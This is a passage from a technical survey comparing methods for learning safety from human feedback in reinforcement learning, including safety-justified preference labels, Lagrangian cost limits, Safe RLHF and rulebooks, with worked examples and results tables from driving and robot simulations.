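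They do offer a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. The proof relies on the slope of the loss. When the model is undecided and predicts 0.5, the slope has a magnitude of 0.5 for a label of 1 and 0.25 for a label of 0.75. Training therefore adjusts the model more strongly on the pairs that safety decided.

This holds only when predictions are uncertain, as stated in the proof. When the model gives the safe clip a probability of 0.95, the pull falls to 0.05, well below that of an efficiency pair whose prediction is still uncertain. Pairs of two unsafe clips, which the proof includes among the safety pairs, exert no pull when the prediction is 0.5. The argument also doesn't establish how the model will score a trade-off that no pair contained, or how the car will drive if the simulator predicts badly. It explains why safety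 labels should have more influence during training, but it doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

### Fewer steps on the grass, and less progress

In the basic game, Kazantzidis and colleagues compared three ways of labelling: a forced choice between two clips, a choice with ties allowed, and DROPJ, which includes the safety questions. Each used 500 labelled pairs. Viewers took 7.1 seconds per pair for a forced choice, 7.4 with ties and 7.9 with DROPJ. Labelling all 500 pairs took about an hour with the forced choice and about seven minutes longer with DROPJ.

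Each trained system then drove ten times on new tracks. The DROPJ car spent significantly fewer steps on the grass than the forced-choice car ($p = 0.0036$) and the car trained with ties ($p = 0.0215$). It slowed down for bends, where the others often did not and clipped the grass or spun out. This caution came with a significantly lower game score than that of the car trained with ties ($p = 0.0058$). The game gives 10 points for each new patch of track and takes away 1 for each step on the grass or kerb. The DROPJ car's score did not differ significantly from that of the forced-choice car.

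The tests compare drives by the best trained model of each kind. They are good evidence that those models behave differently, but weaker evidence that a new labeller and a new round of training would produce the same gap.

To find out how much the label strengths matter, the team trained a model for each of 16 combinations. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the work, give the results. Each cell shows the average score, followed by the share of steps on the grass:

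| Efficiency strength | Safety 0.6 | Safety 0.75 | Safety 0.9 | Safety 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 446; 47.5% | 1,082; 21.4% | 1,272; 13.1% | 1,986; 0.2% |
| 0.75 | −235; 50.9% | 1,014; 19.2% | 1,332; 11.7% | 2,097; 0.0% |
| 0.9 | −365; 56.7% | −173; 53.6% | 1,095; 21.7% | 2,034; 1.1% |
| 1 | −658; 76.5% | −689; 78.8% | 547; 19.2% | 2,423; 6.3% |

The bottom right cell, with both strengths at 1, is effectively the version with ties. The safe clip still wins every pair in which the other clip is unsafe, but the reason has no effect on the label. Reducing the efficiency strength to 0.75 cut the share of steps on the grass from 6.3% to zero and lowered the score by about 13%. Knowing the reasons helped because a program without them couldn't have weakened only the efficiency labels.

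The table also shows that the theorem's guarantee is limited. Strengths of 0.75 for efficiency and 0.9 for safety meet its conditions, but the car trained with them spent 11.7% of its steps on the grass, nearly twice as many as the car trained without reasons. In every row, raising the safety strength from 0.9 to 1 sharply reduced driving on the grass. This may be because weaker safety labels leave smaller differences in reward between good and bad plans, so errors in the reward model more often change which plan scores highest.

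For comparison, a reinforcement learning program with access to the game's own scoring reached about 2,800 points, but its car spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. DROPJ trained entirely inside the learned simulator, so its car never drove on the real track's grass while learning.

### Wrong answers and a second viewer

The label strengths determine how much damage a person's mistake does. The researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers for pairs in which both cars stayed on the road. The forced-choice car and the car trained with ties became much worse. The DROPJ car lost a little of its score and still hardly touched the grass.

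This is because a mistaken efficiency choice in DROPJ changes the label from 0.75 to 0.25, which moves the best-fitting gap from 1.1 points in favour of the better clip to 1.1 points against it. In the other two versions, it changes the label from 1 to 0, and no gap in the wrong direction is large enough to fit a label of 0 perfectly.

DROPJ has the same weakness when safety is involved. When the team corrupted answers on pairs with at least one unsafe clip, DROPJ kept the car mostly off the grass at error rates up to about 10% but failed above about 15%. Those labels have full strength, so a few wrong ones can undo what the model learned about safety.

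A second person labelled the same pairs with the same instructions. Among the pairs that both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 in which a clip was unsafe (about 2%) and on 22 of the 97 others (about 23%). This suggests that people agree far more readily about whether a clip is unsafe than about which of two safe clips is better. That suits DROPJ, which tolerates errors on the kind of pair where viewers disagree more often.

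But the 2% disagreement rate looks better than it is because viewers could skip unclear pairs. Out of 600 pairs, both people skipped 172, some because the simulator had produced garbled pictures and others because the case was debatable. On another 32 pairs with an unsafe clip, one person answered and the other skipped. Counting those as disagreements would raise the rate to about 12%, in the range where DROPJ's performance starts to decline. Skipped pairs do no harm in training because the program leaves them out, but borderline cases would matter more in a system that had to use every pair.

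The car trained on the second viewer's labels also stayed off the grass, and its score was close to the original car's ($p = 0.677$ for the difference), but it drove nearer the edge of the road. The second viewer had treated most borderline clips as safe, while the original viewer had marked them unsafe or skipped them. Even with a yes-or-no question, people have to decide what counts as unsafe, and the car's margin for error depends on their answers.

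Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried a check for careless answers. They trained several reward models on answers known to be correct, then flagged a new answer if it differed too much from the models' average prediction or if the models disagreed about it. In a preliminary test, the check caught clear oversights. It may be less useful for unusual hazards, because the models would have few correct answers to learn from.

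### Several hazards at once

In the harder game, a pothole slows the car abruptly and other cars can collide with it. Viewers labelled 1,000 pairs for the version with only potholes and 1,500 for the version with potholes and other cars. The time per pair rose to 8.7 seconds for the first version and 9.1 seconds for the second.

The basic result held with potholes but no other cars. An efficiency strength of 0.75, with both hazards at 1, reduced contact with grass and potholes compared with a strength of 1 for everything. It also raised the score, because a car stuck in a pothole covers less ground. The engineer could also give priority to avoiding one hazard over the other. When the pothole strength was cut to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When the grass strength was cut to 0.95, the car kept well clear of potholes, even if this meant driving on the grass.

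Once other cars joined the track, weakening the efficiency labels no longer gave a clear advantage. The car hit fewer vehicles but more potholes, and it spent more time on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute this to clips in which the car heads towards an obstacle without reaching it. Both clips in such a pair count as safe, so the viewer then chooses between them and tends to reject the one in which the car is about to crash. That choice gets an efficiency label even though it reflects a concern about safety, so weakening efficiency labels also weakens some of the information about safety. Because each clip lasts only 20 steps, whether a viewer calls it unsafe or merely worse can depend on when it ends.

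Small differences between strengths had visible effects. With potholes and cars at 0.98 and everything else at 1, the car stayed almost entirely off the grass but hit more potholes and other cars. The gap formula makes this less surprising, because 0.98 has a best gap of 3.9 and 1 has no finite best gap. But an engineer would struggle to guess the effect from the strengths alone.

Hazards can also affect each other. When the team lowered only the strength for hitting cars, to 0.98, collisions increased as expected, but so did contact with potholes, because collisions were knocking the car into them. Lowering the pothole strength also led to more collisions, since a car slowed by a pothole is easier for others to hit. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this the carry-over effect. They hope for standard strengths for common tasks, but each new combination of hazards would need testing because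 the side effects depend on how the hazards interact.

### What the safety question leaves out

The program asks viewers whether each clip is safe before it asks which they prefer, and it skips the second question when only one clip is safe. The unsafe clip then loses, however far it travels. Touching the kerb for a moment to gain 200 metres gets the same label as driving across a field to gain nothing. DROPJ therefore can't show whether people would trade a minor safety violation for enough progress, which a direct comparison could have tested.

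Supporters can answer that this is intended. The owner of a delivery robot that works near a playground may not want viewers to trade safety against efficiency, only to recognise danger. That is a reasonable use of the method, but then the questionnaire's designers set the priority. As in the walking-robot experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the labels follow a priority order while the reward adds up points, so the learned penalty is still finite.

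The labels also don't rank one unsafe clip above another. If one car briefly leaves the road and the other stays on the grass throughout, the label is 0.5 and the best-fitting reward gap is zero. Viewers skip the pair if one car is returning to the road while the other is leaving it, because calling them equal could mislead the reward model. The labels therefore offer little guidance on how to recover once something has gone wrong. For example, they don't show that having two wheels on the grass is better than having four.

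*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) addresses a related weakness of plain comparisons, which don't record how much better one option is than another. In its example, a program must cross a grid while avoiding two kinds of bad square, one only slightly worse than the other. A good route compared with a bad one gets the same label as a bad route compared with a slightly worse one. The paper proposes adding a margin to the Bradley–Terry model so that some preferences can count as larger than others. DROPJ's preference strengths do something similar by hand, for different reasons. Viewers could in principle grade unsafe clips too, but this would require another question, and they might agree less about how bad a clip is than about whether it is unsafe.

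Giving "unsafe" as the reason also doesn't tell the reward model what made the clip unsafe. The DROPJ car coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when they changed both. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had associated grey with safety and green with danger. But the safety labels helped on narrower roads. The DROPJ car tried to stay on the road even where it barely fitted, while the car trained with ties could not stay on the road without adjustments to the planner.

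All of this evidence comes from a racing game, and the main results use one person's labels. The game's hazards are easy to see from above, and touching the grass does no lasting harm. Hazards on real roads are often hidden or depend on what another driver does next, so viewers may find them much harder to recognise in a short clip.

### Predicting the reason as well as the choice

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) keep the preference label unchanged and also train the reward model to predict the reasons for the preference. Their simulated off-road robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Viewers compare two routes with the same start, goal and obstacles, pick the better one and tick one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

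The network first converts measurements such as progress and distance to the nearest obstacle into an internal description of each step. One output uses this description to compute the reward, and another uses its average over the route to predict which reasons the viewer ticked. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{choice}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The choice term is the usual loss. The reason term penalises wrong predictions of which reasons people ticked, and the smoothing term penalises large rewards and abrupt changes from one step to the next.

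Learning to predict "safe clearance" as the reason for a choice should push the network's shared representation to include distance from obstacles, which the reward output can then use. But the formula gives a choice based on safety no more weight than one based on a shorter path. DROPJ, by contrast, uses the reason to change how strongly the program learns from a choice.

Nayak and colleagues multiply the reward learned from viewers by a weight and add it to a hand-written reward that already favours progress and penalises collisions and closeness to obstacles. With 350 labelled pairs and a weight of 0.2, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, against 67.5% with the hand-written reward alone. Its average path was also slightly shorter. This comparison tests the learned reward as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the viewers' reasons contributed.

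For that, the team removed parts of the training formula in turn. Three people who didn't know which robot was which also compared the routes. The last column shows how often they preferred each robot's routes:

| Weight on learned reward | Training terms | Success | Clearance from obstacles | Preferred by viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Choice | 66.7% | 1.82 | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Choice, reason | 73.3% | 1.90 | 65.4% |
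| 0.1 | Choice, smoothing | 75.0% | 1.80 | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | All | 78.3% | 1.99 | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choice | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Choice, reason | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | Choice, smoothing | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | All | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

Asking for reasons clearly improved on plain choices. The robot succeeded more often at both weights, and viewers liked its routes far better. But smoothing alone did at least as well on both measures, and it needs no extra answers. Adding reasons to smoothing raised success by about 3 points at the lower weight, lowered it by about 8 at the higher one, and barely changed viewers' preferences.

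Adding reasons increased the robot's distance from obstacles in all four comparisons (the clearance column), which is the most encouraging result for safety. The increases are within the variation between runs at a weight of 0.1, but exceed it at 0.2. Reasons may therefore make the robot stay farther from obstacles even where they don't help it reach the goal.

The experiment doesn't test the safety reason separately, because Nayak and colleagues add or remove all the reasons together. It also has no robot trained to predict something irrelevant, which would show whether any extra prediction task has a similar effect. The full formula scores 73.3% at a weight of 0.2, about four points below the 77.5% at the same weight in the main comparison, so some of the ten-point gain there may be chance.

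In both methods people supply the reason, and the engineer still chooses a number that sets how much it matters. That number is hard to interpret, since no one can tell from a label strength of 0.98 how often the car will leave the road. But the engineer can also use viewers' answers about which clips are unsafe to train a separate score, and then limit how much unsafe behaviour the car is allowed.

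## The case for a separate safety cost with a limit

A limit caps how often the car may do something unsafe. A company might decide that its cars may leave the road at most twice per 100 trips on average, and let the training program determine how much speed to give up.

The reward then measures only progress, and the cost function counts unsafe events. The constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

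$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the average total reward over many runs, $J_C$ is the average total cost, and $d$ is the limit.

### From a limit to a price

Suppose a car has two ways of driving, and the limit is 0.02 unsafe events per trip:

| Policy | Reward per trip | Unsafe events per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0.05 |
| Slow | 80 | 0.01 |

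The fast policy exceeds the limit, but the slow one stays below it, so the car can drive fast on some trips. If it drives fast on a fraction $q$ of its trips, it averages $0.01 + 0.04q$ events, which reaches the limit of 0.02 when $q$ is 0.25. The best mix is therefore 25% fast trips, with an average reward of 85.

The Lagrangian method reaches the same answer by putting a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, on events in excess of the limit:

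$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The fast policy scores $100-0.03\lambda$ and the slow one $80+0.01\lambda$. The scores are equal at $\lambda = 500$, which is the extra reward of driving fast, 20, divided by the extra events, 0.04. The fast policy scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 500 and the slow one scores higher when it is above, so a mix can be best only at $\lambda = 500$.

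The program doesn't know this price in advance. It starts at zero and repeats two steps, first improving the policy at the current price and then changing the price according to how far the policy is from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big\}$$

Let the step size $\eta$ be 1,000. While the weight on the safety cost is below 500, the program picks the fast policy, which exceeds the limit by 0.03, so the weight rises by 30 each round. When the weight is above 500, the program picks the slow policy, which is 0.01 under the limit, so the weight falls by 10 each round. Each rise offsets three falls, so the program settles into picking the fast policy once every four rounds.

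The average over those rounds meets the limit, but an engineer who stopped training at the wrong moment would have only the fast policy. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines this method with the PPO algorithm, reduces the problem by adjusting a neural-network policy a little each round instead of switching between two extremes.

### When the road changes

On a new road, the slow policy earns only 60, and everything else stays the same. With a fixed penalty of 500 per event, fast driving scores 100 − 25 = 75 and slow driving scores 60 − 5 = 55. The car therefore drives fast every time and averages 0.05 events per trip, two and a half times the limit. The constrained solution still drives fast 25% of the time, but its reward drops to 70 and the implied penalty rises to 1,000 per event.

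The main argument for a limit is that it holds the accident rate steady when the roads change, while the penalty for accidents adjusts. A fixed penalty learned on one set of roads can produce a different accident rate elsewhere. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in a driving simulator. The program was given the reward and learned the constraint from simulated answers to its questions. The learned constraint worked better after a change of driving scenario than preferences built into the reward.

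Supporters of a single penalty can fairly object that if avoiding an event is worth 500, the limit makes the company give up 1,000 to avoid one on the new road. If the car makes equal numbers of trips on both roads, separate limits give average rewards that add up to 155. A limit on the average of both roads would let the car always drive slowly on the old road and drive fast on half its trips on the new one, which would raise the total to 160 with the same number of events. But people on the new road would then face three times the risk of people on the old one. Anyone who sets a limit therefore also has to decide which trips to average over.

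### Safe-or-unsafe labels on whole drives

The calculation assumes that someone has already defined an unsafe event. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) considers a case where engineers can write the reward, such as travel time, and know the limit, but can't list every aggressive lane change or risky overtake. In the paper's method, RLSF, an evaluator watches a drive and marks either the whole drive or each segment as safe or unsafe, and a segment counts as unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe.

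The program then has to work out which step made a segment unsafe. In principle, the chance that a segment is safe is the product of the chances for its steps. But if each of 1,000 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is about 0.00004, and training on such tiny numbers is unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead copy the segment's label onto every step and train an ordinary classifier. An unsafe step is always labeled "unsafe", while a safe step gets a mixture of labels, depending on what else happened in its segments. The classifier's best estimate of the chance that a step is safe is the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. Steps with an estimate below one half get a cost of 1, and the others get 0.

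With enough correct labels, the program errs only by counting safe stretches of road as unsafe. For example, a straight stretch before a dangerous bend may appear mostly in unsafe drives, so the program counts it as unsafe too. The learned cost is then never lower than the true cost on average, so a car that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. However, the car may be too cautious.

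RLSF saves the evaluator's time by showing only drives that contain enough unfamiliar states. It converts each state into a short binary code, which similar states tend to share, and records the codes that have already appeared in labelled drives. As the policy settles, it reaches fewer new states, so RLSF makes fewer queries. In one comparison, RLSF used about 1,950 queries and gave better results than random or uncertainty-based selection with a budget of 2,000.

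A script that knew the true cost supplied all the labels. On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. In three highway scenarios, its cars committed violations about as rarely as PPO-Lagrangian's. But the highway tests labeled every step, because an untrained car drove so badly that any longer segment would have been unsafe, so they don't show that people could teach a car by marking whole drives. Labels on whole runs did work in simpler tasks, such as walking under a speed limit.

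A separate cost can also be reused. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with a simple robot and used it, unchanged, to train a four-legged robot. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 40, the four-legged robot averaged a cost of 37 with the reused function and 41 with the true one, but it earned somewhat less reward with the reused function.

### Separate comparisons for reward and cost

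Comparisons can show which of two unsafe drives was worse, which a safe-or-unsafe label can't. The method of collecting separate comparisons for reward and cost came from work on language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe and then rank them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model with the same formula, so that the more harmful answer gets the higher cost.

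Comparisons alone can't support a limit. Adding 10 to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged, and so all the predicted choices. This doesn't matter for a reward, but it could put every safe answer over the limit. Dai and colleagues use the safe-or-unsafe marks to fix the zero point. Write $s=+1$ for an unsafe answer and $s=-1$ for a safe one. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C_{\text{worse}}-C_{\text{better}}\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{worse}}\,C_{\text{worse}}\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{better}}\,C_{\text{better}}\big)$$

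where $\sigma$ turns a gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The last two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on test questions fell from 53% to 2.5%, as judged by crowdworkers. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. That gap may partly reflect which weights they tried. In the worked example, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would make the right mix one of the best options, but seven values spread over that range could easily miss it. Using an adjustable multiplier at least means the team doesn't have to search for the right weight.

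### A correct ranking with the wrong average

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, raise two objections to learning a robot's cost with the plain Bradley–Terry model. One is that the model learns which run is worse, while a limit applies to the average cost across runs. Suppose nine runs in ten have no collisions and the tenth has 30, because the robot gets stuck among obstacles after the first bump. The true average is 3. A learned cost of 5 for the bad run and 0 for the others ranks all ten correctly but gives an average of 0.5. With a limit of 2, the robot would wrongly pass. Li and colleagues argue that this pattern is typical, since one failure often leads to others, and that the plain model tends to understate the cost of the worst runs.

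They also object that a cost function can rank runs accurately and still give them all nearly the same score, which leaves the policy with little guidance on how to improve during training.

Their method, PbCRL, requires unsafe runs to score above a margin $\delta$, called the dead zone, instead of just above zero. For an unsafe run $\tau$ with learned cost $\hat C(\tau)$, the safety term becomes

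$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)$$

If an unsafe run already scores 1, the ordinary term pushes its score up with a strength of 0.27. Setting $\delta=1$ raises that strength to 0.5, so unsafe runs end up further above zero, which raises the average. Another term in the loss favours variation between scores so that they aren't too flat.

PbCRL trains its cost model on 18,000 queries before the policy starts learning and uses 2,000 more while the policy learns. During this second stage, it adjusts $\delta$ until the share of runs that the model classes as unsafe matches the share labeled unsafe. For the robot and driving tests, Li and colleagues computed all the labels from the true cost, so the labels contained no errors.

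The table gives results for three navigation tasks in which a robot has to avoid obstacles. Each cell shows the reward, followed by the true cost:

| Task and limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5; 20.7 | 23.4; 18.5 | 24.3; 27.0 | 5.8; 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8; 36.2 | 3.2; 34.9 | 4.1; 41.9 | 1.1; 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0; 38.3 | 8.7; 37.5 | 9.0; 50.8 | −2.0; 4.3 |

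PbCRL's average cost was within the cost limit on all six tasks, including three further ones in which a robot runs under a speed limit. The plain model's average cost exceeded the limit on five. PbCRL earned less reward than the plain model on every task. The two cost models were almost equally accurate. On Button, the plain model was more accurate, at 82% against 80%, yet its policy exceeded the cost limit by 27%.

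In two simulated highway tasks with a safety cost limit of 0.1, PbCRL averaged 0.07 and 0.08, while the plain model went over the limit in both.

The comparison with RLSF is less informative. Chirra and colleagues had labeled each step in Goal and Push because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. Li and colleagues instead gave RLSF feedback on longer stretches, and they attribute its excessive caution to this. Its poor results are better evidence against labeling long stretches than against RLSF as a whole.

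Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives unsafe runs higher scores than the ordinary loss would, but not that it makes the average correct. A margin of 2 made the robot too cautious. In a simulator, researchers can compare the learned costs with the true ones. Outside a simulator, PbCRL can only match the share of unsafe runs, which is the same whether each of those runs involves one collision or 30.

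### Learning from recordings

Two methods presented in 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, learn entirely from recordings, so the machine doesn't have to try out unsafe behaviour during training.

PreSa, the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, trains a policy directly from human feedback, without a reward model or a cost model. It first trains a reference policy to copy the recorded behaviour, then adjusts the policy to make preferred clips more likely. These preferences compare task performance only. Each clip is also labelled safe or unsafe. A clip's score measures how much more likely its actions are under the adjusted policy than under the reference policy. Safe clips should score above the average and unsafe clips below it. A Lagrange multiplier enforces a minimum for how well the scores separate the two groups, such as an average probability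 of 0.95 for the correct label.

PreSa's limit therefore applies to sorting recorded clips. Raising the minimum makes the policy safer in practice, but a company couldn't translate a minimum of 0.95 into events per trip, which removes much of the appeal of having a limit.

With simulated labels for 10,000 pairs of clips, PreSa met the benchmark's cost limits on 31 of 38 tasks, including all nine in a driving simulator. In those nine, its average cost was about half the limit. A version of Safe RLHF adapted to recordings exceeded the limit by 25% on average but earned slightly more reward. PreSa also needed comparisons between unsafe clips. When the researchers removed pairs in which the preferred clip or both clips were unsafe, its average reward on eight tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and its cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 times the limit. This supports the earlier worry about DROPJ, which treats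 every pair of unsafe clips as a tie.

Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) start *PREFINE* with a policy that is good at its task but unsafe, and use 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones to make it safer. At each recorded moment, the program compares the recorded action with one that the current policy would take. It makes actions from safe recordings more likely and actions from unsafe recordings less likely. It also trains the policy to imitate the safe recordings, which Verma and colleagues selected for high reward, so that the policy stays good at the task.

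The recordings were sorted by the true cost, so these labels were simulated too. The original policies exceeded the limit on all 12 tasks, often by a factor of eight or more, and the repaired policies met it on 11. The loss of reward varied widely. One simulated runner's reward fell only from 0.99 to 0.86, but a rolling ball's fell from 0.95 to 0.41. PREFINE has no multiplier and uses the limit only to sort the recordings, so changing the limit means sorting and training again.

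### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

People's own driving is also evidence of what they consider off limits. Suppose a delivery robot's reward is speed, and a person steering it always goes around a lawn, although crossing it would save ten metres. If the person wants to arrive quickly, the lawn is probably forbidden. Programs that infer constraints from demonstrations start with a known reward, find where the demonstrator gave some of it up, and look for a constraint that would explain why. An early method, by Scobee and Sastry (2020), searches for the constraints under which the demonstrations are most probable.

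This takes many good demonstrations, and it can be unclear why people avoided something. They may have gone around the lawn because it was wet, or because they hadn't noticed the shortcut. Rankings can help. The margin method mentioned earlier (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses a ranking of groups of demonstrations, so nobody has to compare every pair. It assigns a probability to each possible set of constraints and updates it from the ranking. A low-ranked demonstration that crosses the lawn is direct evidence against crossing, which good demonstrations alone can't provide.

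A 2026 result from Verma and colleagues suggests that safe examples may not be enough by themselves. Their baseline policy, trained only to copy safe recordings, exceeded the limit on six of 12 tasks, five of them by a factor of three or more, even though every recording had met the limit. Copying is cruder than inferring a constraint, however, and the number of examples may matter a great deal. In the tests of PreSa, a policy that copied safe recordings from the same benchmark, without the cap of 100 examples, met the limit on five of the same six tasks.

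### Who sets the limit

People supply the labels in these methods, but they don't directly choose how many unsafe events to accept. RLSF takes the limit as given. In PbCRL the limit is implicit in the labels, because a run counts as unsafe when its true cost exceeds the limit. On the Goal task, a run with 20 collisions counts as safe and one with 21 as unsafe. A script can apply this rule perfectly, but few people would watch a robot hit 20 obstacles and call the run safe. Their labels would probably imply a much lower limit, and it would differ from person to person.

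The benchmark limits don't reflect public opinion about risk either. Li and colleagues set looser limits for harder tasks so that the robots could still complete them. When they used a limit of 20 for every task, rewards collapsed on Push and Button for all methods, including the one given the true cost.

A company or regulator setting the limit for a car could start from the rate of injury crashes among human drivers, which people can understand and dispute far more easily than a weight of 41 million points. But crashes would still be rare in the training drives, so the constraint would depend on a model that estimates the chance of a crash.

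### What an average permits in a single trip

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many trips. In the worked example, a passenger on a fast trip faces five times the risk of a passenger on a slow one, and the company still meets its limit. Twenty trips in 1,000 with one event each also count the same as one trip in 1,000 with 20 events. When the cost is a count of events, meeting the limit still ensures that no more than 2% of trips contain an event.

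This ceiling can fail with learned costs, because safe runs score below zero and can offset unsafe ones. If 90% of runs score −1 and 10% score 9, the average is zero, which satisfies PbCRL's learned constraint even though one run in ten is unsafe. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score zero or less, but they judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average score instead, with an adjustable margin.

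Many versions also discount later steps. At a typical rate of 1% per step, an event at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. On a long drive, a car could stay within a limit on discounted cost and still be dangerous near the end.

Setting the limit to zero would rule out any event, but on real roads a car can meet a zero limit on crashes only by staying parked. A zero limit also doesn't guarantee zero events in practice. Chirra and colleagues set the limit to zero in seven benchmark tasks, and in one of them the trained robot still committed violations in 1.9% of its steps.

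Later work on language models tries to make it more certain that a model stays within its cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes one that holds with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a newer method addresses rare, very bad outcomes more directly by constraining the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

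Any such guarantee needs data. To be 95% confident that a car has an event on fewer than 2% of trips, a company would need about 150 independent trips without one. For crashes, the testing problem described earlier applies again.

### Judging safety apart from performance

A separate safety cost is only useful if people can judge safety without being swayed by how well the machine does its task. Dai and colleagues found that asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately helps somewhat. Their crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

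These figures still show a lot of disagreement, and agreement doesn't prove that people judged the two questions separately. If a quick, smooth drive made every viewer more lenient about safety, their marks would agree and still be biased.

The best evidence from driving is the human study of PreSa, which used a simulated intersection and a U-turn. People compared clips for task performance, marked each clip safe or unsafe, and gave an overall preference. They answered each kind of question in a separate run with the clips reshuffled, so that one answer would have less influence on the next. Human evaluators, who didn't know which method had produced each drive, then judged the results:

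| Method | Labels used | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | Performance and safety, separately | 87% | 83% |
| Direct preference learning | Overall preference | 80% | 73% |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | Performance and safety, separately | 70% | 55% |

Evaluators also rated PreSa's drives highest for completing the task. But the test was small, and if each of three training runs supplied ten drives per task, PreSa's lead over overall preferences would be two or three drives per task. PreSa also received more information, with one comparison and two safety marks per pair instead of a single choice. The adapted Safe RLHF did worst despite having separate labels, so separate labels don't help unless the learning method uses them well.

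None of this tests whether people give the same near miss the same safety mark when the car arrives early as when it arrives late. An experimenter could check this by editing only the outcome of a clip. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* avoids the question by trying to recover safety from ordinary choices.

Safety and efficiency are especially hard to separate in driving, because a higher speed gets the car to its destination sooner but can also be dangerous. In the highway tests of PbCRL, progress towards the destination earned reward, while breaking the speed limit, leaving the road and getting too close to other cars added to the cost. A script can apply those definitions consistently, whereas a viewer watching a short clip may not know the speed limit and could mark a fast but legal drive as unsafe. Engineers who already know such a rule can write it down and ask people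 to judge only what the rules leave open.

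## The case for fixing the safety rules and learning only the rest

The law requires a car to stop fully at a stop sign, so engineers don't need to infer this rule from people's choices. Learning it from preferences could even teach the car to roll slowly past the sign, because some drivers prefer that. Supporters of fixed rules want experts to write down the safety requirements and the car to learn only details, such as how hard to brake and exactly where to stop, from people's preferences.

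### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

A rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the version they developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule gives every trajectory a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance.

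The score should measure how badly a car breaks the rule, because the car will sometimes have to break it. If any speed above 45 km/h scored 1, a car that had already exceeded the limit would gain nothing by slowing down. Counting the seconds spent above the limit solves this. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

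Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ breaks less badly. When every rule has its own rank, this is the lexicographic order described earlier.

The experts can also leave some rules unranked. Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane. Getting past it has the highest priority and a short path has the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle come in between, with no order between them. The car has four options, listed from the shortest path to the longest:

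| Option | Gets past | Stays in lane | Keeps clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the obstacle | No | Yes | No |
| Squeeze past | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swing out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swing out further | Yes | No | Yes |

Staying behind is the worst option, and swinging out is better than swinging out further because the route is shorter. The rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against swinging out. People's choices between those two could determine which of the middle rules comes first, without affecting the top rule. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some priorities from data, as well as thresholds such as the minimum clearance.

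### Turning priorities into one number

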